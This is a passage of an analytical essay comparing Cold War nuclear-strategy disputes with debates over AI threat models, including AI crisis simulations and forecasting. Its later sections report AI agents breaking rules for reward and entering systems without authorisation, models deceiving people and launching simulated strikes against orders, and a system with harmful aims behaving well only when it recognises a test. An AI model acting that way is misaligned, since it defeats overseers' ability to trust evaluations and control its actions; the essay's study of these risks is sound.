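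Later that year the director of the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, review the same raw intelligence as the government's own analysts. Nitze was a member, and the historian Richard Pipes wrote the final report, which was far more alarming than the official estimates. Pipes then made the case to the public in Commentary's *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War*. In an interview held by WGBH, a member of the panel recalls that the Carter administration at first rejected its findings. Carter's own national security adviser then appointed a second panel, which came to similar conclusions within a couple of years, and Carter changed American nuclear doctrine. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* quotes Brezhnev's public answer that nuclear war would be "unwinnable" and "madness", but he would have had reason to say so whether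 or not he believed it.

The interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published mostly support Nitze's critics. No one in the Soviet leadership believed the official doctrine that the country could survive a nuclear war. Nearly all the interviewees said they had expected an American first strike. One reason was that satellite photographs showed American missile silos grouped close together and poorly protected. Soviet commanders concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike, since they would not survive long enough to retaliate. Nitze had seen the same silos as a weakness that would tempt the Soviet Union to attack.

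But Nitze was right about some things. The interviews confirm that the Soviet Union wanted superiority in missiles and, until 1980, kept the option of striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. The interviews also depend on memory, which is selective, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with its findings.

The mistake about Soviet fears could have been very dangerous. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

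### Advice that worked either way

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the two sides of this dispute in 1976 as two models of how wars start. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare calls them the deterrence model and the spiral model. In both, a government misjudges its rival and adopts a policy that it expects will make the rival comply but that brings war closer. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, so the remedy is firmness. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid and takes a show of strength as preparation to attack, so firmness makes war more likely.

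Nobody could prove which model fitted the Soviet Union, but some advice was good either way. If the United States moved its missiles to submarines that were hard to find, an aggressive rival could no longer hope to disarm it and would have less to gain from attacking. A frightened rival would not need to worry that the Americans would fire early to avoid losing their force, and it would face no new threat as long as the submarines' missiles were too inaccurate to destroy its silos.

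Whether accurate missiles in vulnerable silos make a country safer, by contrast, depends on which kind of rival it has. They might deter an aggressive rival by threatening the weapons it values, although they also give it something worth destroying. A frightened rival sees them as preparation for a first strike, and in a crisis it has a reason to fire before it loses its own weapons. The two camps could not agree on which kind of rival their country faced.

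Nitze's remedy was partly of the first kind. He proposed building many cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that an attacker would not know where to aim. This makes missiles harder to destroy whatever the enemy's motives are. In 1979 Carter approved a plan of this sort for the new MX missile, with thousands of shelters for 200 missiles. But each MX also carried ten accurate warheads, so it threatened Soviet silos wherever it was based. Reagan cancelled the shelters, and in 1986 the Air Force began putting the missiles in existing silos, where they still posed that threat but lacked the protection of the shelters.

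### Six accounts of what could go wrong with AI

AI strategists have no event comparable to Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues observe that, without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligent systems, policymakers are likely to dismiss them as science fiction. People who take the danger seriously disagree about who or what would cause the harm. Most of the debate is about six threat models.

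Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the strongest form of the loss-of-control model in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so a very capable one with the wrong goals may take control from people even if it isn't hostile to them.

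An AI system that works as intended can still be dangerous if someone uses it to do harm. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could help terrorists or hostile states make new biological weapons.

A third worry is that a few people could use AI to seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone trying to overthrow a government today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems did the work of both and obeyed one person, that check would disappear.

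AI could also lead to war between great powers. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a state may attack its rival's AI programme if it believes the programme will soon give the rival lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility seriously, particularly because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research.

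In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit of ACS Research and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence even if every AI system did what its user intended, because companies and governments that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that do not.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control and dealing with accidents as they arise. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, similarly asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. Viruses, for example, were a threat before modern medicine, when nobody could have imagined them.

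Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss a similar list of five dangers and point out that these rest on substantially different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. If each had a 5 percent chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. This is a good argument for caution, but it is less help to someone choosing between projects, because the threat models often imply opposite choices.

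The case for a single national AI project depends on how one sees the danger. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes eight possible futures based on three disputed questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the lead. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the United States might need something like a new Manhattan Project. If copying is easy, a single project would add little security, because others would soon have whatever it built. Someone who fears a coup would object in either case, since a single project is the easiest kind for a small group to capture.

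### How far apart the forecasts are

Surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly since then, and many people now expect it within ten years.

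The AI Futures Project expects it sooner than most. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in 2027, though the group has since revised its dates more than once. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues count among the proposals to restrict superintelligence development internationally. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired on behalf of some thirty governments, treats a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration before 2030 as all plausible.

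Part of this spread comes from forecasters answering different questions, since some set a much lower bar for AGI than others. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of an experiment with 22 people. Eleven were worried about AI, and their median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, and their median was 0.12 percent. The two groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, and neither changed its estimate much.

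The researchers also asked the two groups to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the answer was likely to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a severely bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome might come. That matters a great deal to a funder with a budget for 2027, but it does not mean that either group thinks AI is safe.

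### When the same action helps or harms

Threat models matter most when they change the sign of an action, so that what helps under one does harm under another. Suppose a funder can speed up an AI developer that is unusually careful. If the main threat is a reckless rival getting there first, this is worth +6 on some scale of benefit. If the main threat is loss of control, it is worth −10, because everyone, including the careful developer, has less time to learn how to control the systems. Let p be the chance that loss of control is the main threat. The expected value is

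6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p

which is zero when p = 0.375. A funder who puts p at 0.25 expects a gain of 2 and should pay. One who puts it at 0.5 expects a loss of 2 and should pay to prevent it. These are not extreme beliefs, and two reasonable people who hold them could spend their money cancelling each other's work.

The payoffs are disputed as well as the probability. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race partly for safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for more safety work at the critical moment. If he is right, speeding up the careful developer might be worth +2 even when loss of control is the main threat, and no value of p would make it harmful. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes that China will neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that Washington will want to use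 its lead for safety. If racing provoked a rival that had been holding back, and so cut the benefit from +6 to +2, the sign would change at p = 2/12, or about 0.17.

Which game the players are in also depends on the threat model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. A state that races alone gets 4 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is better whatever the other side does. But if a race between the two would probably end in loss of control, the 2 becomes −2, and the best reply to a racing rival is to hold back and take the 0. If racing alone is nearly as dangerous, the 4 becomes 1, and neither state has any reason to race. Nuclear theorists could leave Soviet motives unresolved because both of Jervis's models made the same assumption about how much harm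 a nuclear war would do. In AI, the amount of harm is also in dispute.

At p = 0.375, the funder would gain a lot from finding out which threat model is right. Acting without knowing is worth nothing on average, but a funder who knew could pay only when the main threat was the rival, and would gain 6 × 0.625, or 3.75, on average. This is a good reason to expect macrostrategists to keep working on these questions, if evidence can be found.

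They can also look for measures that help under every threat model, as protected missiles did under both of Jervis's. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests some that would be useful in most of its eight futures, in areas including computing power, energy, basic research and risk management. But it defines success partly as keeping America's advantage over China, so its list won't reassure anyone who fears a war between the two countries or a coup in Washington.

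Even research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, which sounds harmless, may reduce one danger while increasing another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have written elsewhere about a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse, in which a system that reliably obeys is safer with well-meaning users but more dangerous with malicious ones. Resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, may be the best candidate for a measure that avoids this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it, as do many people who worry about misuse. It would do little against a hostile superintelligence, but it is hard to see how it would help one. Nuclear strategists were luckier because their most robust advice was also their most important.

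### Whether the incidents of 2026 are creating a shared view

Nobody seriously disputes that AI agents entered real computer systems without authorisation several times in 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a higher reward. Concern and calls for slower development both increased afterwards.

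But an event only brings people closer to agreement if one side expected it more than the other did. Suppose a funder puts p at 0.3, and so expects to gain 1.2 from speeding up the careful developer. If the incidents were three times as likely in a world where loss of control is the main threat as in one where it isn't, the odds that it is rise from 3:7 to 9:7. This raises p to about 0.56 and turns the expected gain into an expected loss of 3. If the incidents were equally likely in both worlds, p and the expected gain stay the same.

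People have interpreted the same incidents differently. Those who worry about loss of control see agents pursuing a goal past the limits people set. Those who worry about misuse focus on what a criminal could do with the same agents. Anyone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology can call the incidents security failures of the kind engineers have been fixing for decades. People who want to race, including the Trump administration, still answer calls for regulation by pointing to the risk of losing ground to competitors.

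Two Pentagon officials drew different lessons from the Cuban missile crisis. According to *Preponderance Lost*, another chapter of the Nitze biography, McNamara thought that both sides had come close to disaster and had no reason to risk it again. Nitze thought that the Soviet Union had backed down because the United States was stronger, and that the United States must stay stronger. The crisis frightened nearly everyone and helped to bring about the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year, but it did not settle the question of what Soviet leaders wanted.

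The incidents may do something similar for AI. They have made it harder to claim that agents never break out of their limits, and they have given governments a reason to warn each other about accidents. They have probably also lowered the value of speeding up a careful developer, whatever p is, since some of the agents belonged to companies that present themselves as careful. But the harm was small compared with what any of the first five threat models predicts, so people have to infer the larger danger from it, whereas Hiroshima was itself an example of the harm in question.

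### Settling without agreement

Nuclear strategy settled despite the dispute over Soviet intentions. In *Beyond Deterrence*, a reassessment of American nuclear policy, the historian Gavin finds a consensus on the core ideas, above all that nobody can win a full-scale nuclear war. Much of the Cold War debate was about how many weapons to build, which kinds, and what strategies they should serve. Hawks and doves repeated their positions for decades, but within a shared framework. Gavin also thinks much work remains on topics "once long thought settled", including how and why the United States uses its nuclear weapons.

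AI macrostrategy could settle by stalemate too. The camps already have their own books, funders and favourite policies, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment suggests that a few weeks of careful argument does little to change minds. Disagreement might even make the field settle sooner, if researchers concluded that further debate was pointless and each camp turned to its own projects.

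A stalemate over AI would be less comfortable than the nuclear one. Nuclear hawks and doves could both support protecting the retaliatory force, so the most important policy did not have to wait until they agreed on the rest. If AI camps stop talking to each other, some will go on speeding up developers while others try to slow them down. But as long as AI keeps changing, new systems will keep giving people reasons to reconsider p, which makes a lasting stalemate less likely than it was in the 1970s.

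The nuclear dispute became much clearer only some fifteen years after Nitze's article, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and its generals were willing to talk. AI strategists have no comparable source of evidence to wait for. If the main threat is loss of control, the most decisive evidence would come from building a system capable of taking control, and by then their advice would be of little use.

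## AI systems as participants in strategic reasoning

AI strategists have no equivalent of the Soviet generals whom nuclear researchers could interview, but they can question the technology itself. Unlike a nuclear warhead, some AI systems can already read a paper on deterrence, play a head of state in a simulated crisis or draft a case for slowing AI development. If AI systems take part in strategic reasoning, they might speed up research on AI strategy, invalidate its earlier conclusions or take it out of human control. The outcome depends largely on whether they act as advisers in a crisis, as researchers, or as parties with aims of their own.

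### Computers and war games at RAND

People have used computers to reason about nuclear war since the 1950s, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. RAND built its own computer, the JOHNNIAC, which was running by 1953. Before Kahn became famous as a strategist, he worked at RAND on Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a result by running a random process many times. In the mid-1950s RAND's social scientists also ran political games, in which teams of specialists played governments in an invented crisis. Schelling later ran similar games for American officials.

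States have also automated many parts of their nuclear systems since the 1960s (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

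RAND's computers worked only on the assumptions analysts gave them, and the players in the war games were people. Schelling valued the games because nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to him, but other players might think of them. A program that counted surviving bombers could not suggest such moves. A language model can at least propose a move that nobody had listed, so AI macrostrategy does differ from nuclear strategy in this respect.

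RAND's tools probably also helped nuclear strategy settle. They worked best on questions that could be answered with numbers, such as how many missiles would survive an attack, and analysts could refine those numbers for years without needing a new concept. When Brodie complained that his colleagues knew little history, he was partly complaining about this habit. AI tools could have the same effect on macrostrategy, since they improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

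### AI models as leaders in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play games in which each side controlled an invented nuclear power. The two powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads and a larger army. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not.

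On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides chose at the same time. The actions came from a thirty-step ladder adapted from one of Kahn's, running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moved them one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

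At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefield targets, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times an accident turned a less severe choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight steps on the ladder that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender.

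Payne also checked whether nuclear threats and strikes made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that involved using nuclear weapons. These results seem to fit poorly with deterrence theory, which holds that a threat each side can carry out should make the other side cautious.

The result is weaker evidence about deterrence than it appears. Every game began with a crisis in which one side was already pressing for advantage, so the tournament could not record any war that deterrence had prevented. It measured something closer to what Schelling called compellence, using a threat to make someone stop or retreat, which he thought was harder than deterrence.

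The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player that stepped down after a nuclear strike lost ground, while one that matched the strike held its position. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose all-out war, but casualties were not part of the victory conditions. A purely calculating human player would often have escalated too under these rules.

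The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied the records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The comparison with the models is rough because those games had different rules, but it suggests that the models lacked a kind of restraint that people brought to the games.

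The models also behaved differently when time was short. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models because it kept choosing restraint and its opponents learned to take advantage. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, several by suddenly jumping to extreme nuclear threats. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made the model reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance, but he cannot test the idea from outside the company. He also admits that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he used.

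### Later tests of AI advice on nuclear weapons

Nobody seems to have repeated the tournament with newer models, but other researchers have since tested AI systems on nuclear decisions in different ways. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, posed 151 scenarios written by international relations experts to eight models, in thousands of variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, 1.9 percent of the time.

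Part of the gap between 1.9 percent of answers and 20 out of 21 games is arithmetic. An average game in the tournament had about 16 turns, with two players, so there were about 31 decisions in which somebody could use nuclear weapons. If each decision carried a 1.9 percent chance, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one use would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

Nuclear use would then occur in nearly half of the games even though any single answer would look restrained. The rest of the gap probably comes from the tournament's rules and the pressure that builds over a long contest, which a single question cannot reproduce.

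Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, reordering the options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising, and seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when that country was North Korea. That might be sound advice for a weak and isolated state or a stereotype learned in training, and the test results don't show which.

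The language a model reasons in can change its decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent 2026) tested models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory in every version. In the version where the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to do all the analysis in English raised the English prompt's launch rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese left it at 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so the models might behave differently if they thought the decision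 was real.

Leo Keay describes a more concrete approach in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then ran it through hundreds of versions of future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually occurred when a country was about to lose a regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Stalemates and pauses were more common than clear victories. He thinks the King's College simulations give little insight into how a real crisis would escalate. His results agreed with exercises he ran with people, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because the model had also been given lessons from war games.

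The tests consistently show that an AI adviser's recommendations depend heavily on how someone sets up the question. Simulations might still break a stalemate in nuclear theory by adding a new method to a field that has had to rely on a handful of crises. Keay suggests using them to find out which assumptions lead to escalation, without treating them as predictions. This seems sensible, but there is no record of nuclear wars to check the simulations against, and a researcher who tries enough wordings could probably find support for either side of the argument over protecting Europe.

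### Too much trust and too little

No government has said it will let an AI system decide to use nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised in some form to keep humans in control. An AI adviser can still influence the person who decides, depending on how much that person trusts it. Horowitz describes how trust in a technology typically changes. When the technology is new, people expect too much of it and stop looking for its mistakes, a habit called automation bias. After some disappointments, they trust it less than it deserves, even while it improves. With more experience, their trust comes to match what it can do.

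His example of someone who was right not to trust a system is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when the country's early-warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly judged that the system had made an error and reported a malfunction.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million, and a warning system always detects a real attack but also raises a false alarm one night in 10,000. In a million nights it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. An officer who has heard that the system is right 99.99 percent of the time may easily believe that an alarm is almost certainly real. An AI judging the alarms would have a further weakness, because developers would have to train it on simulated attacks.

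In experiments that Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not point out, and followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. His example of the opposite error, trusting technology too little, is from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals kept their soldiers on muzzle-loading rifles although better rifles were available. A nuclear commander would make the same error by ignoring a good system's warning that an alarm was false.

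Horowitz thinks a country's confidence in its second-strike capability will determine how much risk it takes with AI. A country that is sure it can retaliate has time to check an alarm and little reason to hand decisions to a machine. A country that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of an attack has more reason to automate, so he thinks Russia, North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to do so than the United States. If he is right, second-strike capability, one of the main ideas of nuclear strategy's golden age, still explains behaviour that nobody in that period had thought about.

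Estimates of how an AI adviser will behave are likely to go out of date much faster. People need time to learn what a system can and cannot do before their trust matches its ability, and companies replace their leading models every few months. An officer who had concluded from long experience that GPT-5.2 was cautious would have been wrong about how it behaved near a deadline, and perhaps would have learned nothing about its successor. In this role, AI therefore makes the practical side of nuclear strategy change more often but leaves its basic concepts mostly unchanged.

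### Leaving questions for later AI

AI systems could affect macrostrategy more directly by doing the research. Supporters of a "just-in-time" approach to AI strategy argue that people should therefore concentrate on decisions that someone has to make before AI makes vastly more strategic research possible. They reason that people today have far more open questions than time, and that work done now on a question that can wait until then will be worth very little.

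They define the early period as ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. Their rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range from a year and a half to fifteen. With steady growth, capacity would multiply each year by about 2.5 if it takes five years, by over 20 if it takes a year and a half, and by about 1.4 if it takes fifteen.

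On this view, people should study how the next few years of AI development will go, whether a coup or a dangerous bid for power by an AI system could happen before superintelligence, which checks on power will stop working, and which uses of AI would be worth speeding up. Supporters explicitly reject the idea that these questions are settled and that the answers only need carrying out. They think people should mostly leave alone the design of legal systems for living with superintelligent agents, the division of resources in space, and detailed terms for bargains with AI systems.

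They also want people to keep working on basic concepts, partly because AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it can invent better ones. People would then do work like that of nuclear strategy's golden age, and AI would do the kind of refinement that filled the decades after it.

### How much to postpone

One critic accepts the main point but calculates how far it applies. Suppose a topic has importance w and researchers have put x units of work into it. If returns are logarithmic, the work so far is worth w × log x, and one more unit adds about w/x. Doubling the work therefore always adds the same amount, and each extra researcher adds less than the last.

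Now suppose that, before anyone needs the answer, AI does 100 times as much work on the topic. A unit of work done today then adds only about 1 percent of what it otherwise would. If p is the chance that this happens, today's unit is worth roughly

(1 − p) × w/x

A research community gets the most from its people when one more unit of work is worth the same on every topic. That means dividing effort in proportion to (1 − p)w, where p is the chance that AI will do the work later and w is the topic's importance. A topic with a 50 percent chance should get half as much effort as an equally important topic that cannot wait, and one with a 90 percent chance should get a tenth. If a hundred researchers were divided between a topic that cannot wait and an equally important one that AI might do later, 33 would work on the second topic if the chance were 50 percent, and about nine if it were 90 percent.

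So a question that can probably wait is worth less effort now, but usually still worth some. The critic adds that the best project in one area is often more than twice as good as the best in another. Suppose a researcher's best idea about space governance is three times as good as her best idea about the next two years. She should still work on space governance if p is 0.5, because 3 × 0.5 is more than 1, but not if p is 0.9, because 3 × 0.1 is less than 1.

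The disagreement is then mainly about p. The critic is reluctant to put p above 90 percent for most topics. Outside researchers may not get access to the best systems, for example if the fastest progress happens inside a company that does no strategic research. AI abilities may also improve unevenly, with engineering far ahead of philosophy. And people may need the analysis sooner than expected, since a new idea takes time to spread among the people who must act on it.

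The supporters think p can be higher than that. If AI brings enormous progress in many fields at once, they expect the easier tasks to get done long before the hardest ones. They say someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that people would have much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

They also object to treating p, the chance that AI help arrives in time, as a simple discount. Work done today on a late topic matters only in worlds where that help does not arrive in time, and people may have more influence in those worlds, or less. If they have three times as much and p is 0.9, a late topic has weight 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. An urgent topic matters in both kinds of world, so its weight is 0.9 + 0.3, or 1.2. The late topic should then get a quarter as much effort as the urgent one, rather than the tenth that a simple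 discount gives. If people have a third as much influence in those worlds, the share falls to less than 4 percent. The supporters are unsure which is nearer the truth, and think it may matter more to raise the chance of getting good AI advice in time.

Other commenters gave reasons to do some postponable work now. A task is easier to automate after someone has done it well by hand. Early norms, such as how companies treat AI systems that might be conscious, could last even after people find better arguments. Some preparations, such as defences against engineered diseases, take a long time to build however good the advice is.

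If the field followed the just-in-time advice, it would partly settle through deliberate neglect. The neglect would be temporary if the AI researchers arrived, but an outsider counting new ideas in, say, 2030 could easily mistake it for the end of the subject.

### Whether AI researchers would settle the field

Extra capacity settles a field only if it grows faster than the field's subject changes. In the turnover model from the discussion of speed, the share of questions with a valid answer levels off at r/(r + d), where r is how fast researchers answer open questions and d is how fast answers expire. Here r and d are continuous rates, which can exceed 1, so the model can cover very fast research. If r is 3 per year, an open question waits four months for an answer on average. The numbers are again invented.

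| | r | d | Questions answered in the long run | Answers replaced each year, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing field, human researchers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 19% |
| AI speeds up strategy research tenfold | 3 | 0.5 | 86% | 43% |
| AI speeds up strategy research and AI progress tenfold | 3 | 5 | 37.5% | 188% |
| AI doubles the speed of strategy research and speeds up AI progress tenfold | 0.6 | 5 | 11% | 54% |

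If AI sped up only strategic research, the field would come close to settling by answer. But systems good enough to do strategic research would probably also be doing research on AI, so the facts would change faster too. If strategy and AI research speed up equally, the share of valid answers stays the same, but researchers replace the whole subject nearly twice a year. Hardly any human reader could keep up. The field would still exist, but humans would no longer do its work, and the people it advised would be taking its conclusions on trust. If AI turns out better at engineering than at strategy, the last row applies and most of what strategists think they know will be out of date.

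With 100 times the capacity, progress might be much less than 100 times faster. Some questions depend on evidence that more thinking can't produce any sooner, such as how another government reacts.

### How good AI is at forecasting and strategy

Pruet and colleagues, writing at OpenAI in February 2026, claim that within the previous year AI had become able to forecast world events about as accurately as experts. OpenAI sells such systems, so the claim needs independent support. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters, still found the best human forecasters more accurate than the best AI system, but estimated that the gap would close in about a year. Both claims can be true if the experts Pruet and colleagues refer to are less accurate than the best forecasters, as experts often are.

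Forecasting is probably the part of strategy that AI will master first, because every forecast about an event eventually turns out right or wrong. Pruet and colleagues conclude from recent AI history that deep learning, the method behind current systems, will solve any problem where developers can measure success and have enough data and computing power. Strategic advice rarely meets these conditions. For example, nobody can rerun the 2020s to see whether slowing AI development would have gone better. The same paper lists as an open question what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating.

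The crisis tournament illustrates the gap between forecasting and judgement. The models mostly predicted each other's moves fairly well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a ladder whose top step was 1,000. But the models' forecasts tended to fail at the moment that decided the game. In one deadline game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. On that turn GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, an accident escalated it to all-out war, and Gemini lost. People also discount risks they have identified, and a model's warning could still be useful to a human who gave it more weight than the model did.

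AI systems can already produce plenty of text. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They add that output on that scale cannot yet change the foundations of national power, either because AI is not capable enough or because people have not found the right methods. Quality was also the problem when METR's staff judged that all the evaluations AI systems had designed for them were useless. A hundredfold increase in strategic capacity would have to come from more work that people have reason to believe, not just more text.

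### Parties that can read the theory

An AI system with its own aims could study the theory that describes it. Nuclear strategists faced a similar situation, since Soviet analysts could read *Foreign Affairs*. But Wohlstetter's advice to protect the retaliatory force did not depend on secrecy, and it worked even better if Soviet leaders had read it. Game theorists look for equilibria, which also do not depend on secrecy because no player gains by changing its behaviour even after it knows what everyone else will do.

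Some advice about AI might work even when AI systems know about it. If several independent checks would catch any attempt by a system to sabotage its developer's work, the system gains nothing by trying, even if it has read about the checks. Other advice works only while the system does not know about it, as does much of the testing that developers now rely on.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has harmful aims. Developers give it ten tests. A system with good aims passes them all. A system with harmful aims misbehaves on any test it takes for real use, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which happens with probability t. It passes all ten with probability t¹⁰. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system which passed everything still has harmful aims is

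0.1 × t¹⁰ / (0.1 × t¹⁰ + 0.9)

If the system recognises half of the tests, this chance is about 0.01 percent, and the developers have learned a great deal. If it recognises nine in ten, the chance is 3.7 percent. If it recognises 99 in 100, the chance is 9.1 percent, and the developers have learned almost nothing. Systems learn from published text, so an article that explains a test may increase the share of tests that the next generation of models recognises. A conclusion about how to check AI systems can therefore stop holding because someone published it, and conclusions would keep changing for this reason even if AI progress slowed.

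There is some evidence for this mechanism, but little that harmful aims lie behind it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during evaluations that it was probably being tested. The models in the crisis tournament also used strategists' ideas. Gemini described a reputation for unpredictability as a tool, which is close to Schelling's argument that seeming irrational can be an advantage. Payne points out that nobody had taught the models this reasoning for the game. But the instructions mentioned "escalation control", and the profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, so the models may have been playing a role.

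*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which some of the twelve models tested deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. A system that disobeys in a simulation may only be imitating stories about disobedient machines, but that would hardly reassure a government that relied on it. The paper also describes two countries that sign an arms control treaty while each uses its own AI model to help make decisions. Inspectors can count missiles, but they have no way to verify that a model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation.

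If AI systems come to have lasting aims, the theory of how to deal with them could still settle, provided its conclusions hold even when the systems know them. A theory that depends on hidden tests would keep changing as long as the systems could learn. People would also know less about what the systems wanted than American strategists knew about what the Soviet Union wanted, since they could not even assume that the systems wanted to survive.

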